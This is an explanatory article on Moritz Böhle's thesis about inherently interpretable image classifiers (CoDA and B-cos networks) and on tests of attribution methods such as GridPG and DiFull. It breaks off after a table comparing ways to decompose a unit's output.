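# Moritz Böhle's PhD thesis on inherently interpretable deep neural networks

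## What the thesis means by a faithful explanation

Deep neural networks are layered mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers, and they are the standard way to get a computer to recognise what a picture shows. They learn their rules from examples, not from a programmer, so a trained network doesn't come with an explanation of why it labelled a picture as it did. Most research on this problem leaves the trained network unchanged and computes an explanation afterwards. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Designing Inherently Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2024), Moritz Böhle argues for changing the network itself so that every decision comes with an exact summary that people can read.

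Böhle did the research at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, with Bernt Schiele and Mario Fritz as advisers, and defended the thesis at Saarland University on 3 May 2024. It draws on ten papers that he wrote with colleagues from 2019 on. In Part I he tests existing ways of explaining networks, using a study of Alzheimer's classifiers and two papers on how to evaluate explanations. Part II, the core of the thesis, covers four papers on two new families of networks, CoDA and B-cos. Part III covers two papers in which explanations are used as a training signal. Part IV is separate from the rest and covers contrastive learning, a way of learning from unlabelled images.

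### Explanation, faithfulness, interpretation

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and puts out one raw score for each class it knows, such as "goldfinch" or "jay". This raw score is the logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities. The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

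Suppose a picture has only three pixels, with brightness 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and the weights for "goldfinch" are 2, −1 and 5. The pixels contribute 1.8, −0.2 and 0, which add up to a logit of 1.6. These contributions fully explain the logit. The first pixel raised it a lot, the second lowered it a little and the third had no effect.

Böhle defines his terms for deep networks, where no such list of contributions is readily available. An *explanation* is a simplified representation that faithfully describes a model, or an aspect of it, and is meant to answer a specific question in a way people can easily understand. In the thesis, that question is nearly always which input features were most relevant to the decision. *Faithfulness* is how accurately a representation reflects the given aspect of the model. An *interpretation* is a simplifying approximation of a complex model, from which one can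 make an explanation. A model is *inherently interpretable* if its designers built it so that a simplified representation of its computations exists.

That last definition is weaker than its name suggests. It requires a simplified representation to exist but sets no minimum for how simple it must be, and Böhle grants that the degree can vary. At one extreme, a network's architecture and full list of parameters describe the computation perfectly but simplify nothing. At the other, a popular method called class activation mapping uses the linear transformation in the last layer to represent the whole network. Böhle also doesn't apply the first definition strictly. Taken literally, it means that an unfaithful heatmap is not an explanation, but he still speaks of unfaithful explanations, as is usual in the field. In practice he treats faithfulness and ease of understanding as two scales, and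 an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

His own example of the difference is the gradient, the list of numbers that gives, for each pixel, how fast the logit changes when that pixel changes a little. Near any one image x, a network f behaves almost like a linear function:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ, for small changes δ

So the gradient ∇f(x) faithfully describes the network in a small neighbourhood of x, but it doesn't answer Böhle's question. In the three-pixel classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, 2, −1 and 5. The largest weight belongs to the third pixel. The model would react most strongly if that pixel lit up, but it was dark, so it contributed nothing to the score of 1.6. Reading the gradient as a ranking of reasons is therefore a mistake, even though every number in it is correct. In deep networks, gradients are also often so noisy that people can make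 little of them even as a measure of sensitivity.

Faithfulness and understandability are therefore separate requirements, and Böhle adds a third, that the network should classify about as well as an ordinary one. Earlier models met at most two of the three. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, classify well. For each input, a linear transformation summarises such a network faithfully, but the resulting pictures are hard to read. The Self-Explaining Neural Networks that David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018 give more stable and readable explanations but are less accurate. Böhle claims that B-cos networks are the first to do well on all three requirements.

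### What an Alzheimer's classifier seemed to show

Post-hoc methods explain a network that has already been trained, and they play no part in its design or training. If they were reliable, they would make past and present networks transparent without any redesign, and engineers could go on building for accuracy alone. The most popular are attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to the output and usually display the scores as a heatmap.

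Part I opens with a case where the approach looks good. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a network to tell the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people. They used 969 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 193 patients and 151 controls from the public Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative database. They put all of each person's scans in either the training set or the test set, and the network reached 87.96% accuracy on the test scans.

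They then compared two ways of drawing a heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same in every layer. A parameter β sets how much inhibiting contributions count, and at β = 0 only positive contributions receive a share. Guided backpropagation, the other method, computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network's rectifying units. Its heatmap shows the absolute size of what remains.

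Guided backpropagation and LRP both mostly highlighted regions that Alzheimer's disease is known to damage, including the hippocampus, which shrinks as the disease advances. But the guided backpropagation maps looked much alike for patients and controls, whereas LRP assigned far more relevance in patients than in controls. In correctly classified patients, LRP also tended to assign more relevance to the hippocampus when it was smaller, with a correlation of −0.56 between relevance and volume. For guided backpropagation the correlation was 0.096, no different from chance.

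An LRP heatmap that highlights the hippocampus agrees with neurology, but, as Böhle acknowledges in the thesis, this doesn't show that the network used that region. To check that, one would already have to know which parts of the scan the network used. When Böhle and colleagues raised the LRP setting β from 0 to 1, the correlation weakened from −0.56 to −0.36, although the network and the scans stayed the same. They took this as a sign that low values of β have more neurobiological relevance, which may well be right. But treating it as evidence of faithfulness would be circular, since it would mean choosing the explanation that best fits what a doctor expects to see.

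Later work on the same database shows that the worry applies in practice. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained one network design on eight versions of the scans. Software had removed the skull from four versions, a routine step called skull-stripping. In six versions, including some of the skull-stripped ones, they had turned every point black or white, which removes most of the texture of grey and white matter. Networks trained on skull-stripped scans reached 81.6% accuracy with the texture and between 78.1% and 81.6% without it, so they can hardly have needed it. Networks trained on scans with both skull and texture intact reached only 71.1%. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on volume and above all on the brain's outline, which skull-stripping had sharpened, and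 they call this a shortcut. Some of the same researchers had already reported, in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022), an Alzheimer's classifier that depended on image features outside the brain.

This shows that a network can reach respectable accuracy on these scans while relying on a shortcut, though it doesn't prove that the 2019 network did. A heatmap in the right place can rule out a shortcut only if one already trusts the heatmap. Misplaced trust matters here because, in human studies that Böhle cites, people trusted a model more when its predictions came with explanations, and some would even accept a less accurate model to get them.

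### The grid localisation test

An evaluator needs a case where the correct explanation is already known, and the usual tests don't supply one. A common test checks whether a heatmap falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. This assumes that the network relies on the object itself. If the network recognises ships by the water around them, for example, a heatmap that correctly shows this gets a low score. Another test deletes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how fast the network's confidence drops. But an image with deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and the shape of the deleted area may itself influence the output.

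With the CoDA networks, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced the grid localisation test, which he also calls GridPG. They take images that a network classifies correctly and with high confidence, each of a different class, and tile them into an n × n grid. They then ask an attribution method to explain the logit for one of the classes and compute

Lᵢ = (positive attribution inside image i) / (positive attribution in the whole grid)

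A perfect score is 1. A method that spread its attribution evenly would score 1/n², or 0.25 on a 2 × 2 grid. Attribution anywhere inside the correct image counts, including on background such as water, so the test does not favour the object over the background.

However, the test assumes that the network finds no evidence for a class in the other images in the grid. This assumption can fail when the grid contains two breeds of dog. The network processes the entire grid and pools the results, so the second dog's ears may raise the score for the first dog's breed. A heatmap that marks both dogs loses points under the test, even though it may accurately show what affected the score.

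### DiFull: cutting off the other images

Rao, Böhle and Schiele removed the ambiguity in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) by cutting the connections. They called their test DiFull, for "fully disconnected", and extended the work in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). Sukrut Rao, the first author, wrote the code and ran all the experiments. Böhle helped design the study and shared the writing equally with Rao.

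1. Select images that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 0.99 when it receives them singly.
2. Arrange four of them in a 2 × 2 grid, with two images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners and other classes in the remaining two.
3. Pass each image through the network's convolutional layers separately, so that no filter reaches across a border.
4. Give each image its own classification head, the final layers that turn detected features into logits, and leave every head without any connection to the other three images.
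5. Ask an attribution method to explain the class in one of the two matching corners, and measure the share of positive attribution that falls on that corner.

After step 4 the other three images cannot influence the logit, so any credit they receive is an error, regardless of how the network recognises dogs. The class is repeated to detect methods that highlight everything resembling it, whether or not the network used it. Rao ran the test on two standard networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with 2,000 attributions per method. Each method was applied at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. Further architectures and a second dataset gave similar results.

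GradCAM, one of the most widely used methods, failed. It works on the feature maps of a late layer, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. For each map, GradCAM averages the gradient of the logit over all positions and uses the average as a single weight for the whole map, which discards the information about where the pattern affected the logit. It then adds up the weighted maps. If a map responds to dog ears and the ears in the top-left corner raised the score, the map also gets a high weight in the bottom-right corner, where there are ears too. In Rao's results, the heatmaps lit up both corners, although only one was connected to the logit. RISE, which covers the picture with random masks and records how the output changes, had a different problem. It assigned some importance to pixels that often shared a mask with important pixels, and about half of its heatmaps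 were noisy.

Two gradient-based methods passed almost perfectly. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, which in the three-pixel classifier gives exactly the contributions 1.8, −0.2 and 0. Integrated Gradients is similar but averages the gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. A disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero, so its score is also zero. The methods' success follows from this arithmetic and is little evidence that their heatmaps are useful. On the ordinary grid test, at the input layer, both methods placed positive attribution outside the right image nearly as often as inside it.

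At the last convolutional layer, they localised about as well as GradCAM, which people normally use only there. Much of GradCAM's good reputation therefore comes from having the easier task of explaining only the last few steps of the computation. Rao, Böhle and Schiele also found that blurring an Integrated Gradients heatmap greatly improves its localisation. On VGG-19, a blurred map for the whole network localised better than GradCAM did for the final layers. But the blur used a window 257 pixels wide on a grid of 448 pixels, which removed the fine detail that is the reason for explaining the whole network.

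LRP did best overall, with high scores on both tests at every depth, which counts against dismissing post-hoc methods wholesale. But the scores depended heavily on the choice of propagation rule. Böhle shows how fragile they are with a construction that inserts an extra layer with two additional units into the DiFull network. Both units sum the activity of the disconnected images, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so they cancel in the next layer and the network's output stays the same for every input. Yet a rule that passes relevance back only along positive contributions, as LRP with β = 0 did in the Alzheimer's study, passes it through the positive unit alone and so assigns nearly all of it to images that had no influence. No one would build such a layer by accident, but it shows that the method that scored highest can give opposite explanations for two networks that compute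 the same function.

Because nobody uses a network with its connections cut as they are in DiFull, Rao also ran a milder version, DiPart, which leaves the convolutional layers intact and only restricts which region each head pools. The results hardly changed. Böhle himself states a more serious limit, which is that passing DiFull is necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution method. The test does not measure whether the heatmap marks the right features within the correct image. If the network recognised a dog by the grass around it and the heatmap marked the dog's face, the score would still be a perfect 1.

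So DiFull shows that some methods are unfaithful, but it does not show that any method is faithful. Nor does it show by itself that post-hoc explanation must fail. Böhle's general case against post-hoc explanation is about training. A post-hoc method applies the same procedure to any network, however the network was trained. He cites earlier findings that two common kinds of explanation, plain gradients and the attention maps of transformers, look drastically different depending on the training procedure. For gradients, at least, training must change how well people can understand the explanation rather than how faithful it is, because a gradient correctly describes the network's local behaviour under any training. If training affects the readability of an exact description this much, one can start from a description that is exact by construction and try to train the network so that the description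 is readable.

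## Dynamic linearity and alignment pressure in CoDA networks

The exact description that Böhle starts from is a linear classifier with one change: its weights may differ from picture to picture. He calls this property dynamic linearity and writes it as

y = W(x)x

Here x is the list of pixel values and y is the list of logits. W(x) is a matrix of weights with one row for each class and one column for each pixel value. Multiplying the "goldfinch" row by the picture, entry by entry, gives the contribution map for "goldfinch". Its entries add up to the goldfinch logit, just as 1.8, −0.2 and 0 added up to 1.6 in the three-pixel classifier.

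A network keeps this property if each of its layers has it. If one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, together they multiply it by six, and matrices combine in the same way. For three layers, with a₁ and a₂ as the outputs of the first two,

W(x) = W₃(a₂) · W₂(a₁) · W₁(x)

Once the network has processed a picture, every matrix on the right is fixed, so the product describes that computation exactly. Software can compute a row of W(x) without computing the full product. It runs one backward pass, as it would for a gradient, but treats each layer's matrix as a constant.

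Exactness alone does not make a linear summary informative, however, because one can write any score f(x) in this form. For example, the weights f(x)·x/‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x, give back f(x) when multiplied by x. The contribution map is then the picture with its values squared and rescaled, and it would look the same for any two networks that gave the picture the same score. A linear summary is informative only if the network actually computes with those weights, and people can read it only if the weights resemble something in the picture.

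### ReLU networks and self-explaining networks

Ordinary ReLU networks meet, or nearly meet, the first condition. For a given picture, each ReLU unit in effect multiplies its value by 1 or 0. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that a ReLU network's output exactly equals its gradient times its input if its units have no biases (constants added to their sums). Biases add terms to the output that don't belong to any pixel.

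To show how hard the resulting maps are to read, Böhle compares those of three ReLU networks with those of his first design, the Convolutional Dynamic Alignment (CoDA) network. On a photograph of a peacock, the ReLU maps show scattered positive and negative specks, whereas the CoDA map highlights the eyespots in the feathers. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced CoDA networks in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) and developed them further in *Optimising for Interpretability* (2021).

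A small experiment in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) suggests one reason for the noise. In its artificial dataset, each example carries its signal in one of five possible places. A ReLU network with one hidden layer could in principle have put its weight on the right place for each example, but after standard training it put equal weight on all five. Its gradient therefore showed what matters for the task in general, not what mattered in that example. After adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, the same kind of network did single out the right place, so the fault lay in the standard training rather than the architecture.

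More recent work shows that exact linear summaries are widely available, even for models that were not trained to make them readable. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats parts of the computation as constants, in the language models Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. For a given text, the resulting matrices reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million.

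The closest forerunner of CoDA is the self-explaining neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, compute the output as

f(x) = θ(x) · h(x)

where h(x) is a short list of features, such as learned concepts or simply the pixels, and a deep network predicts the coefficients θ(x). They point out that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They therefore add a penalty during training that keeps θ(x) close to the rate at which the output really changes with the features, so that similar inputs get similar coefficients.

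Böhle objects that the network that predicts θ(x) remains unexplained. CoDA networks instead build W(x) layer by layer, from units whose weights all face the same constraint. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026), where "aligned" means that the explanation directly produces the prediction, doesn't treat the unexplained predictor as a defect. It credits self-explaining networks with pioneering this form and faults them only for having to learn their concepts, accepting that the black box moves from the features to the coefficients. CoDA networks don't entirely remove this black box, since their weights also depend non-linearly on the input, but they add a reason for the weights to look like it.

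### The Dynamic Alignment Unit

That reason comes from the network's building block, the Dynamic Alignment Unit. It computes a weight vector from its input and then applies the weights to the same input:

w(x) = g(ABx + b), output = w(x) · x

Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the vector b. If x has d entries, B compresses it to r entries, where r is smaller than d and is called the rank, and A expands the result back to d entries. The function g then changes the length of the vector without changing its direction. One version sets the length to 1. Another, called squashing, keeps the length below 1, with long vectors scaled to nearly 1 and short ones to nearly 0.

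The limit on length does most of the work. The product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

w(x) · x = ‖w(x)‖ ‖x‖ cos(angle) ≤ ‖x‖

Neither ‖w(x)‖ nor the cosine can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed the length of the input. It reaches that limit only when the weights have length 1 and point in the same direction as the input. Take the input (3, 4), which has length 5. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point the same way and give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The weights (1, 0) are just as long but give only 3, and (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to the input, give 0. An ordinary unit could compensate for poor alignment with longer weights, such as (10, 0), which would give 30. A Dynamic Alignment Unit has to turn its weights towards the input instead. Training that rewards large outputs therefore pushes weights and inputs into alignment, an effect Böhle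 calls alignment pressure.

The low rank of AB prevents the unit from copying every input. If it could, it would reach its limit every time and the weights would show only the input. Because the unit can reproduce only a few patterns, its average output is highest when it stores the ones that occur most often. Böhle illustrates this with three images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He made 3,072 noisy samples of them and trained a single unit of rank 3, with b set to zero, to maximize its average output. The three eigenvectors of the trained AB, the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, showed the original digits without the noise. The noise was different in every sample, so storing it would not have raised the average output.

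In a CoDA network, these units replace the filters of an ordinary convolutional network. Each unit processes one small patch at a time and computes new weights for every patch. Since a unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, the network's output also has an upper limit that training can't raise. Böhle argues that the network can only produce large logits if the units in all its layers align with their inputs. Each row of W(x) is a weighted sum of first-layer weight vectors, so it will tend to resemble the picture if those vectors do. But when alignment is imperfect in many layers, the product of their matrices may not be well aligned, and whether the maps are readable in practice has to be tested by experiment.

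The design also has a bias towards bright pixels. A black pixel is zero in all three colour channels, so it can't contribute to the output, even when its darkness is important. Böhle corrects for this by adding the negative of the image as three more channels. Each pixel becomes (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b), so a black pixel has three entries equal to 1.

### Binary cross-entropy and temperature

A classifier should give large outputs only for the right class, so Böhle trains CoDA networks with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. The sigmoid function, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), turns each logit y into a probability. The loss is −log σ(y) for the correct class and −log(1 − σ(y)) for every other class. Training therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the rest, and the weights come to reflect what distinguishes the classes. In one test with noisy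 digits, a network misclassified a 3 with an extended top stroke as a 5. In the weights for "3", that stroke had negative values, and the background noise, which was unrelated to the labels, didn't show up.

But the pressure fades as the network improves. For the correct class, the loss changes with the logit at a rate of 1 − σ(y). This is 0.5 at a logit of 0, about 0.007 at 5 and about 0.00005 at 10. A network that already reaches 10 has almost no reason to align its weights any further. This effect is called saturation, and Böhle counters it by dividing the network's output by a constant T, the temperature, and adding a fixed offset b₀ before the sigmoid:

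probability = σ(W(x)x / T + b₀)

Ignoring the offset, an output of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995 at T = 1 but only 0.5025 at T = 1,000. To reach the same probability at T = 1,000, the network has to produce an output a thousand times larger. Raising T would achieve little in an ordinary network, because training could scale up the weights. In a CoDA network the weights can't grow, so the network has to align them better.

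On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, localisation improved as Böhle raised T, but accuracy fell slightly, from 93.6% for the best model, at T = 10, to 93.2% at T = 1,000. Adding a penalty on the size of the entries in W(x) had a similar effect. Without the penalty, the maps in that experiment were noisy, and even a weak one made them much clearer. A strong penalty improved localisation further but made the predictions less stable when pixels were removed. Readable maps therefore depend on how strongly training encourages alignment as well as on the units themselves.

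### Accuracy and the quality of the maps

In 2021, CoDA networks reached between 93.0% and 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on how they limited the weights and encoded the input. Böhle compares these with published results, including 93.4% for VGG-19, 93.6% for ResNet-110 and 95.0% for a wide ResNet. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a CoDA network reached 54.4%, or 58.4% when training also used randomly altered copies of the images. VGG-16 had reached 52.2% without such copies and 56.4% with them, and ResNet-110 had reached 55.6%. CoDA networks were therefore about as accurate as common networks of the time on small images, though the TinyImageNet model needed 62 million parameters, compared with 2 million for ResNet-110.

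Böhle cites an accuracy of 78.5% on CIFAR-10 for self-explaining networks, about 15 percentage points below CoDA networks. This gap overstates what the design of the CoDA unit achieved. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used CIFAR-10 mainly for illustration, with a fairly small network whose accuracy they described as on par for its size. No one compared the two designs at equal size and with equal training, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the design.

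Böhle evaluated the contribution maps on the grid localisation test with nine images per grid, where evenly spread attribution would score 0.11. On both datasets, the maps scored higher than every post-hoc method he applied to the same CoDA network, including GradCAM, Integrated Gradients and, on TinyImageNet, RISE. On CIFAR-10, they also scored higher than the post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary ResNet-56.

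In a second test, he removed up to a quarter of the pixels, starting with those that a map ranked as least important, and tracked the probability of the correct class. If the ranking is right, the probability should hold steady or rise. The contribution maps did about as well as occlusion, which has an advantage in this test because it covers parts of the picture and measures the effect directly. The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but this doesn't guarantee that the maps will do well. When a pixel is removed, the network computes a new W(x), and the logit could change by much more than that pixel's contribution. The result is therefore good evidence that the maps capture more than an exact breakdown of the logit.

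In one version of the network, a small learned layer turned each 3 × 3 patch of pixels into a set of features before the CoDA layers. Removing the features with the smallest contributions had little effect, as expected, but removing the pixels at the centres of the same patches made confidence drop sooner. The contributions applied to the features, so it was a mistake to read them as scores for single pixels.

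### Hybrid networks and the cost of alignment

The best evidence that alignment matters, and not only linearity, comes from networks that combine CoDA layers with conventional ResNet layers. Böhle split a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 into five segments. Starting from the output end, he replaced one to four segments with CoDA layers and trained only the new layers. Because a ResNet is a ReLU network, he could compute linear contributions at any depth in each hybrid. He computed them at the segment boundaries and ran the grid test on each set of maps.

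The maps localised well when only CoDA layers lay between the explained features and the output, but the scores dropped when a ResNet segment came in between. Depth alone can't explain the drop, because hybrids with more CoDA layers kept good scores for features closer to the input. The comparison is flawed in that the ResNet segments have biases that the maps leave out, but it still supports Böhle's claim that linearity without alignment pressure isn't enough.

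He repeated the experiment on ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, using a ResNet-50. Again the maps stayed good to a greater depth as he added CoDA layers, but this time accuracy fell:

| Segments replaced | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 76.1% |
| 1 | 93.6% | not reported |
| 2 | 93.4% | 74.7% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 71.7% |
| 5 | not applicable | 71.4% |

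Even the last ImageNet hybrid began with ResNet layers, so its good maps explained the decision in terms of intermediate features, not pixels. Böhle expected further tuning to recover some of the lost accuracy, but long training times kept him from optimising the CoDA design properly, both on the full dataset and on a subset of 100 classes. On that subset, a network made only of CoDA layers reached 76.5% accuracy, while the best of four ResNet-50 models trained with the same procedure reached 79.16%.

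A Dynamic Alignment Unit needs far more parameters than an ordinary filter because it has to store the two matrices that generate its weights. In one of the later layers of a CIFAR-10 model, a unit of rank 32 needs 36,864 parameters for a patch where an ordinary filter would need 576. Böhle found a more efficient version, which limits an upper bound on the length of w(x) and never has to compute the full weight vector. In a trial on ImageNet, it used 9.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 30.0 and took 8.7 minutes instead of 14.1 for the same number of training steps, but it still needed both matrices for every unit. Böhle therefore looked for a unit that could achieve dynamic linearity and alignment pressure with a single weight vector, and this became the B-cos transformation.

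## B-cos networks and how far a linear summary explains a decision

An ordinary unit's weighted sum, w · x, equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w), where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between weights and input. In *B-cos Networks* (2022), Böhle, Fritz and Schiele changed this formula in two places. They fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, and they multiplied the sum by a power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹, with ‖w‖ = 1

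The designer chooses B before training. At B = 1 the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear. At higher values, the factor shrinks the output whenever weights and input point in different directions. For the earlier input (3, 4), the weights (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input, so the unit gives 3 at B = 1 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 at B = 2. The weights (0.6, 0.8) point the same way as the input, so their cosine is 1 and the unit gives 5 for both values of B.

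As in the CoDA unit, the limit on the output pushes the weights to align with the input. But a B-cos unit stores a single weight vector, like an ordinary filter, and only rescales it for each input.

Böhle illustrates the effect of B with two small classification problems. Both contain the same cluster of red points, but the other points lie in different places. At B = 1, the best weights reflect the boundary between the groups, so they differ sharply between the two problems. As B rises, the best weights converge on the same direction in both. Böhle calls such weights "angular prototypes" because the unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble them.

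### From one unit to a whole network

For a given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so a B-cos unit computes a weighted sum with rescaled weights. In the example with B = 2, the weights (1, 0) become (0.6, 0). A layer of these units multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrices of successive layers multiply into a single matrix W(x), as in a CoDA network. The network needs no ReLU because the units are non-linear when B is above 1.

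Böhle again trains with binary cross-entropy and sets the fixed offset so that a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a wrong class at a logit of 0 already has a probability of only 0.001. Increasing the positive evidence for the right class therefore lowers the loss most.

Biases would make the summary W(x)x incomplete, as they do in ReLU networks. To measure the effect, Böhle trained B-cos versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of normalisation layer and left the biases in. In some of them, including the one with the commonly used batch normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the gap between the two highest logits. A contribution map of such a network would leave out most of the difference between the top two classes. He therefore removed all biases from his convolutional networks.

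Normalisation layers keep the values inside a network on a stable scale by subtracting a mean, dividing by a standard deviation, multiplying by a learned factor and adding a learned constant. Böhle drops the constant and treats the division as multiplication by a number fixed for the given input. Subtracting the mean of the current input is linear, so it can stay. After training, however, batch normalisation subtracts a stored average computed from the training data. Böhle removes this step too, because the average doesn't come from the input image.

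Vision transformers cut an image into patches and mix information between them by attention, which gives each patch a weighted sum of values from all patches. The network computes the weights from the patches themselves, so attention already multiplies the input by a matrix that depends on the input. Böhle leaves the attention weights and values as they are, because that worked best, and replaces the linear step that follows. Transformers also add a learned vector to each patch to encode its position. Part of the logit comes from these vectors, so the contributions of the pixels no longer add up to the whole logit. Böhle found that this did not make the maps harder to read, and leaves transformers without this extra term to future work.

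### Accuracy and localisation

On CIFAR-10, Böhle varied B in a network of nine convolutional layers. Each unit had two B-cos transformations and passed on the larger result, which kept the network non-linear even at B = 1. Accuracy was 93.5% at B = 1, peaked at 93.8% at B = 1.25, and fell to 93.2% at B = 2 and 92.4% at B = 2.5. Localisation in the grid test improved markedly over the same range. Because only B changed, this is cleaner evidence for alignment pressure than the results from the hybrid CoDA networks.

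He converted standard architectures and compared their ImageNet accuracy with the published accuracy of the ordinary versions. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and localisation is the average score in the grid test on 3 × 3 grids.

| B-cos network | Epochs | Accuracy | Difference from ordinary version (points) | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% |
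| ResNeXt-50 | 90 | 75.6% | −2.0 | 91.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 90 | 76.6% | −1.7 | 91.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2% | −2.1 | 85.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% |

The B-cos networks thus lost little accuracy with the older architectures and more with ConvNeXt, a newer one. Böhle points out that the developers of the 600-epoch recipe had tuned it for ordinary ConvNeXt networks. He also trained ordinary networks without biases, and the B-cos ResNet-50 was 2.4 points more accurate than the ordinary bias-free version. Much of the accuracy loss may therefore come from removing biases, though someone choosing a network would still compare a B-cos network with the best ordinary one. Accuracy and localisation still conflict to some degree, since longer training made ResNet-152 more accurate but lowered its localisation by six points.

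The built-in maps localised far better than most post-hoc methods. They scored 90.2% on the B-cos ResNet-50, while Integrated Gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on the ordinary ResNet-50. GradCAM came closer, but it explains only the last layers. Most post-hoc methods did better on B-cos networks than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the networks themselves are easier to explain.

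The smallest B-cos transformer was 10.3 points less accurate than an ordinary one with the same training, but the gap was only 0.7 points for the largest. Putting four convolutional layers in front of the largest transformer reduced the gap to 0.1 points, with an accuracy of 77.8%, and raised localisation from 74.0% to 87.3% on 2 × 2 grids.

### Exact maps that are hard to read

Some networks without bias terms still learned biases. Böhle found that a B-cos ResNet-18, among others, used the edge of the picture as a substitute for these terms. Every picture has a top edge, so the network could take a large positive contribution from it for every class and then use features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The maps were correct, but they repeatedly highlighted the edge.

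When Böhle subtracted the average map over all classes, the edge vanished and the object stood out. This subtracts the same amount from every logit, so the ranking of classes doesn't change. Both maps are therefore exact and fit the same ranking, even though they highlight different parts of the image. The original map is useful for explaining why a logit is high, and the new one for explaining why it is higher than the rest. Böhle makes a similar comparison for uncertain decisions. One photograph got 74.6% for "ram" and 68.4% for "worm fence", and the difference between the two maps separates the evidence for the animal from the evidence for the fence.

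He changed the training rather than correcting the maps afterwards, setting the target probability for each wrong class to 1/C instead of 0. With the offset, a network meets that target at a logit of 0, and lowering the logit further doesn't reduce the loss. The new maps concentrated on the object.

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) found that a grid pattern covered the maps of standard B-cos networks so heavily that the maps were, in their judgment, unfit for clinical use. They traced the pattern to layers that shrink the image by keeping only every second value. Detail too fine for the smaller image then turns into a false regular pattern, which enters W(x) and so the map. The group, which includes Schiele, filtered out the fine detail before each shrinking step. On a pneumonia dataset with a ResNet-50,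 the overlap between the maps and boxes marking the disease rose from 4.7% to about 10%. But the share of positive contributions inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to between 20% and 21%, so the maps looked cleaner without improving on every measure. The original grid pattern accurately showed how the unfiltered network had weighted the pixels.

Böhle's colour pictures of B-cos explanations are also less complete than the contribution maps. Because the network receives each colour channel together with its negative, he can convert a row of W(x) back into colours, and the result often looks like the object. But he draws only pixels with a positive contribution and sets their opacity by the length of their weights. Evidence against the class is missing from the picture, so its contents don't add up to the logit.

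### From an exact sum to what mattered

Böhle's central argument is that W(x)x is a faithful summary because it equals the logit exactly, and that the contribution map therefore shows which features mattered. The equality holds for his convolutional networks, but not for transformers with position vectors. It isn't unique to B-cos networks, since many ordinary networks can be rewritten the same way, as *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also points out.

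The step from exact to faithful is harder to defend, because a single output has many exact decompositions. The unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 is enough to show this. The example is not Böhle's, but it follows by arithmetic from his definition. For a positive first input, the unit computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² / √(x₁² + x₂²)

which gives 9/5 = 1.8 for the input (3, 4). The second input appears only in the denominator, so it lowers the output. If it were 0, the output would be 3. Here are four ways to divide the 1.8 between the inputs:

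| Method | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution map | 1.8 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient | 2.952 | −1.152 |
| Shapley values | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Output divided in proportion to squared inputs | 0.648 | 1.152 |

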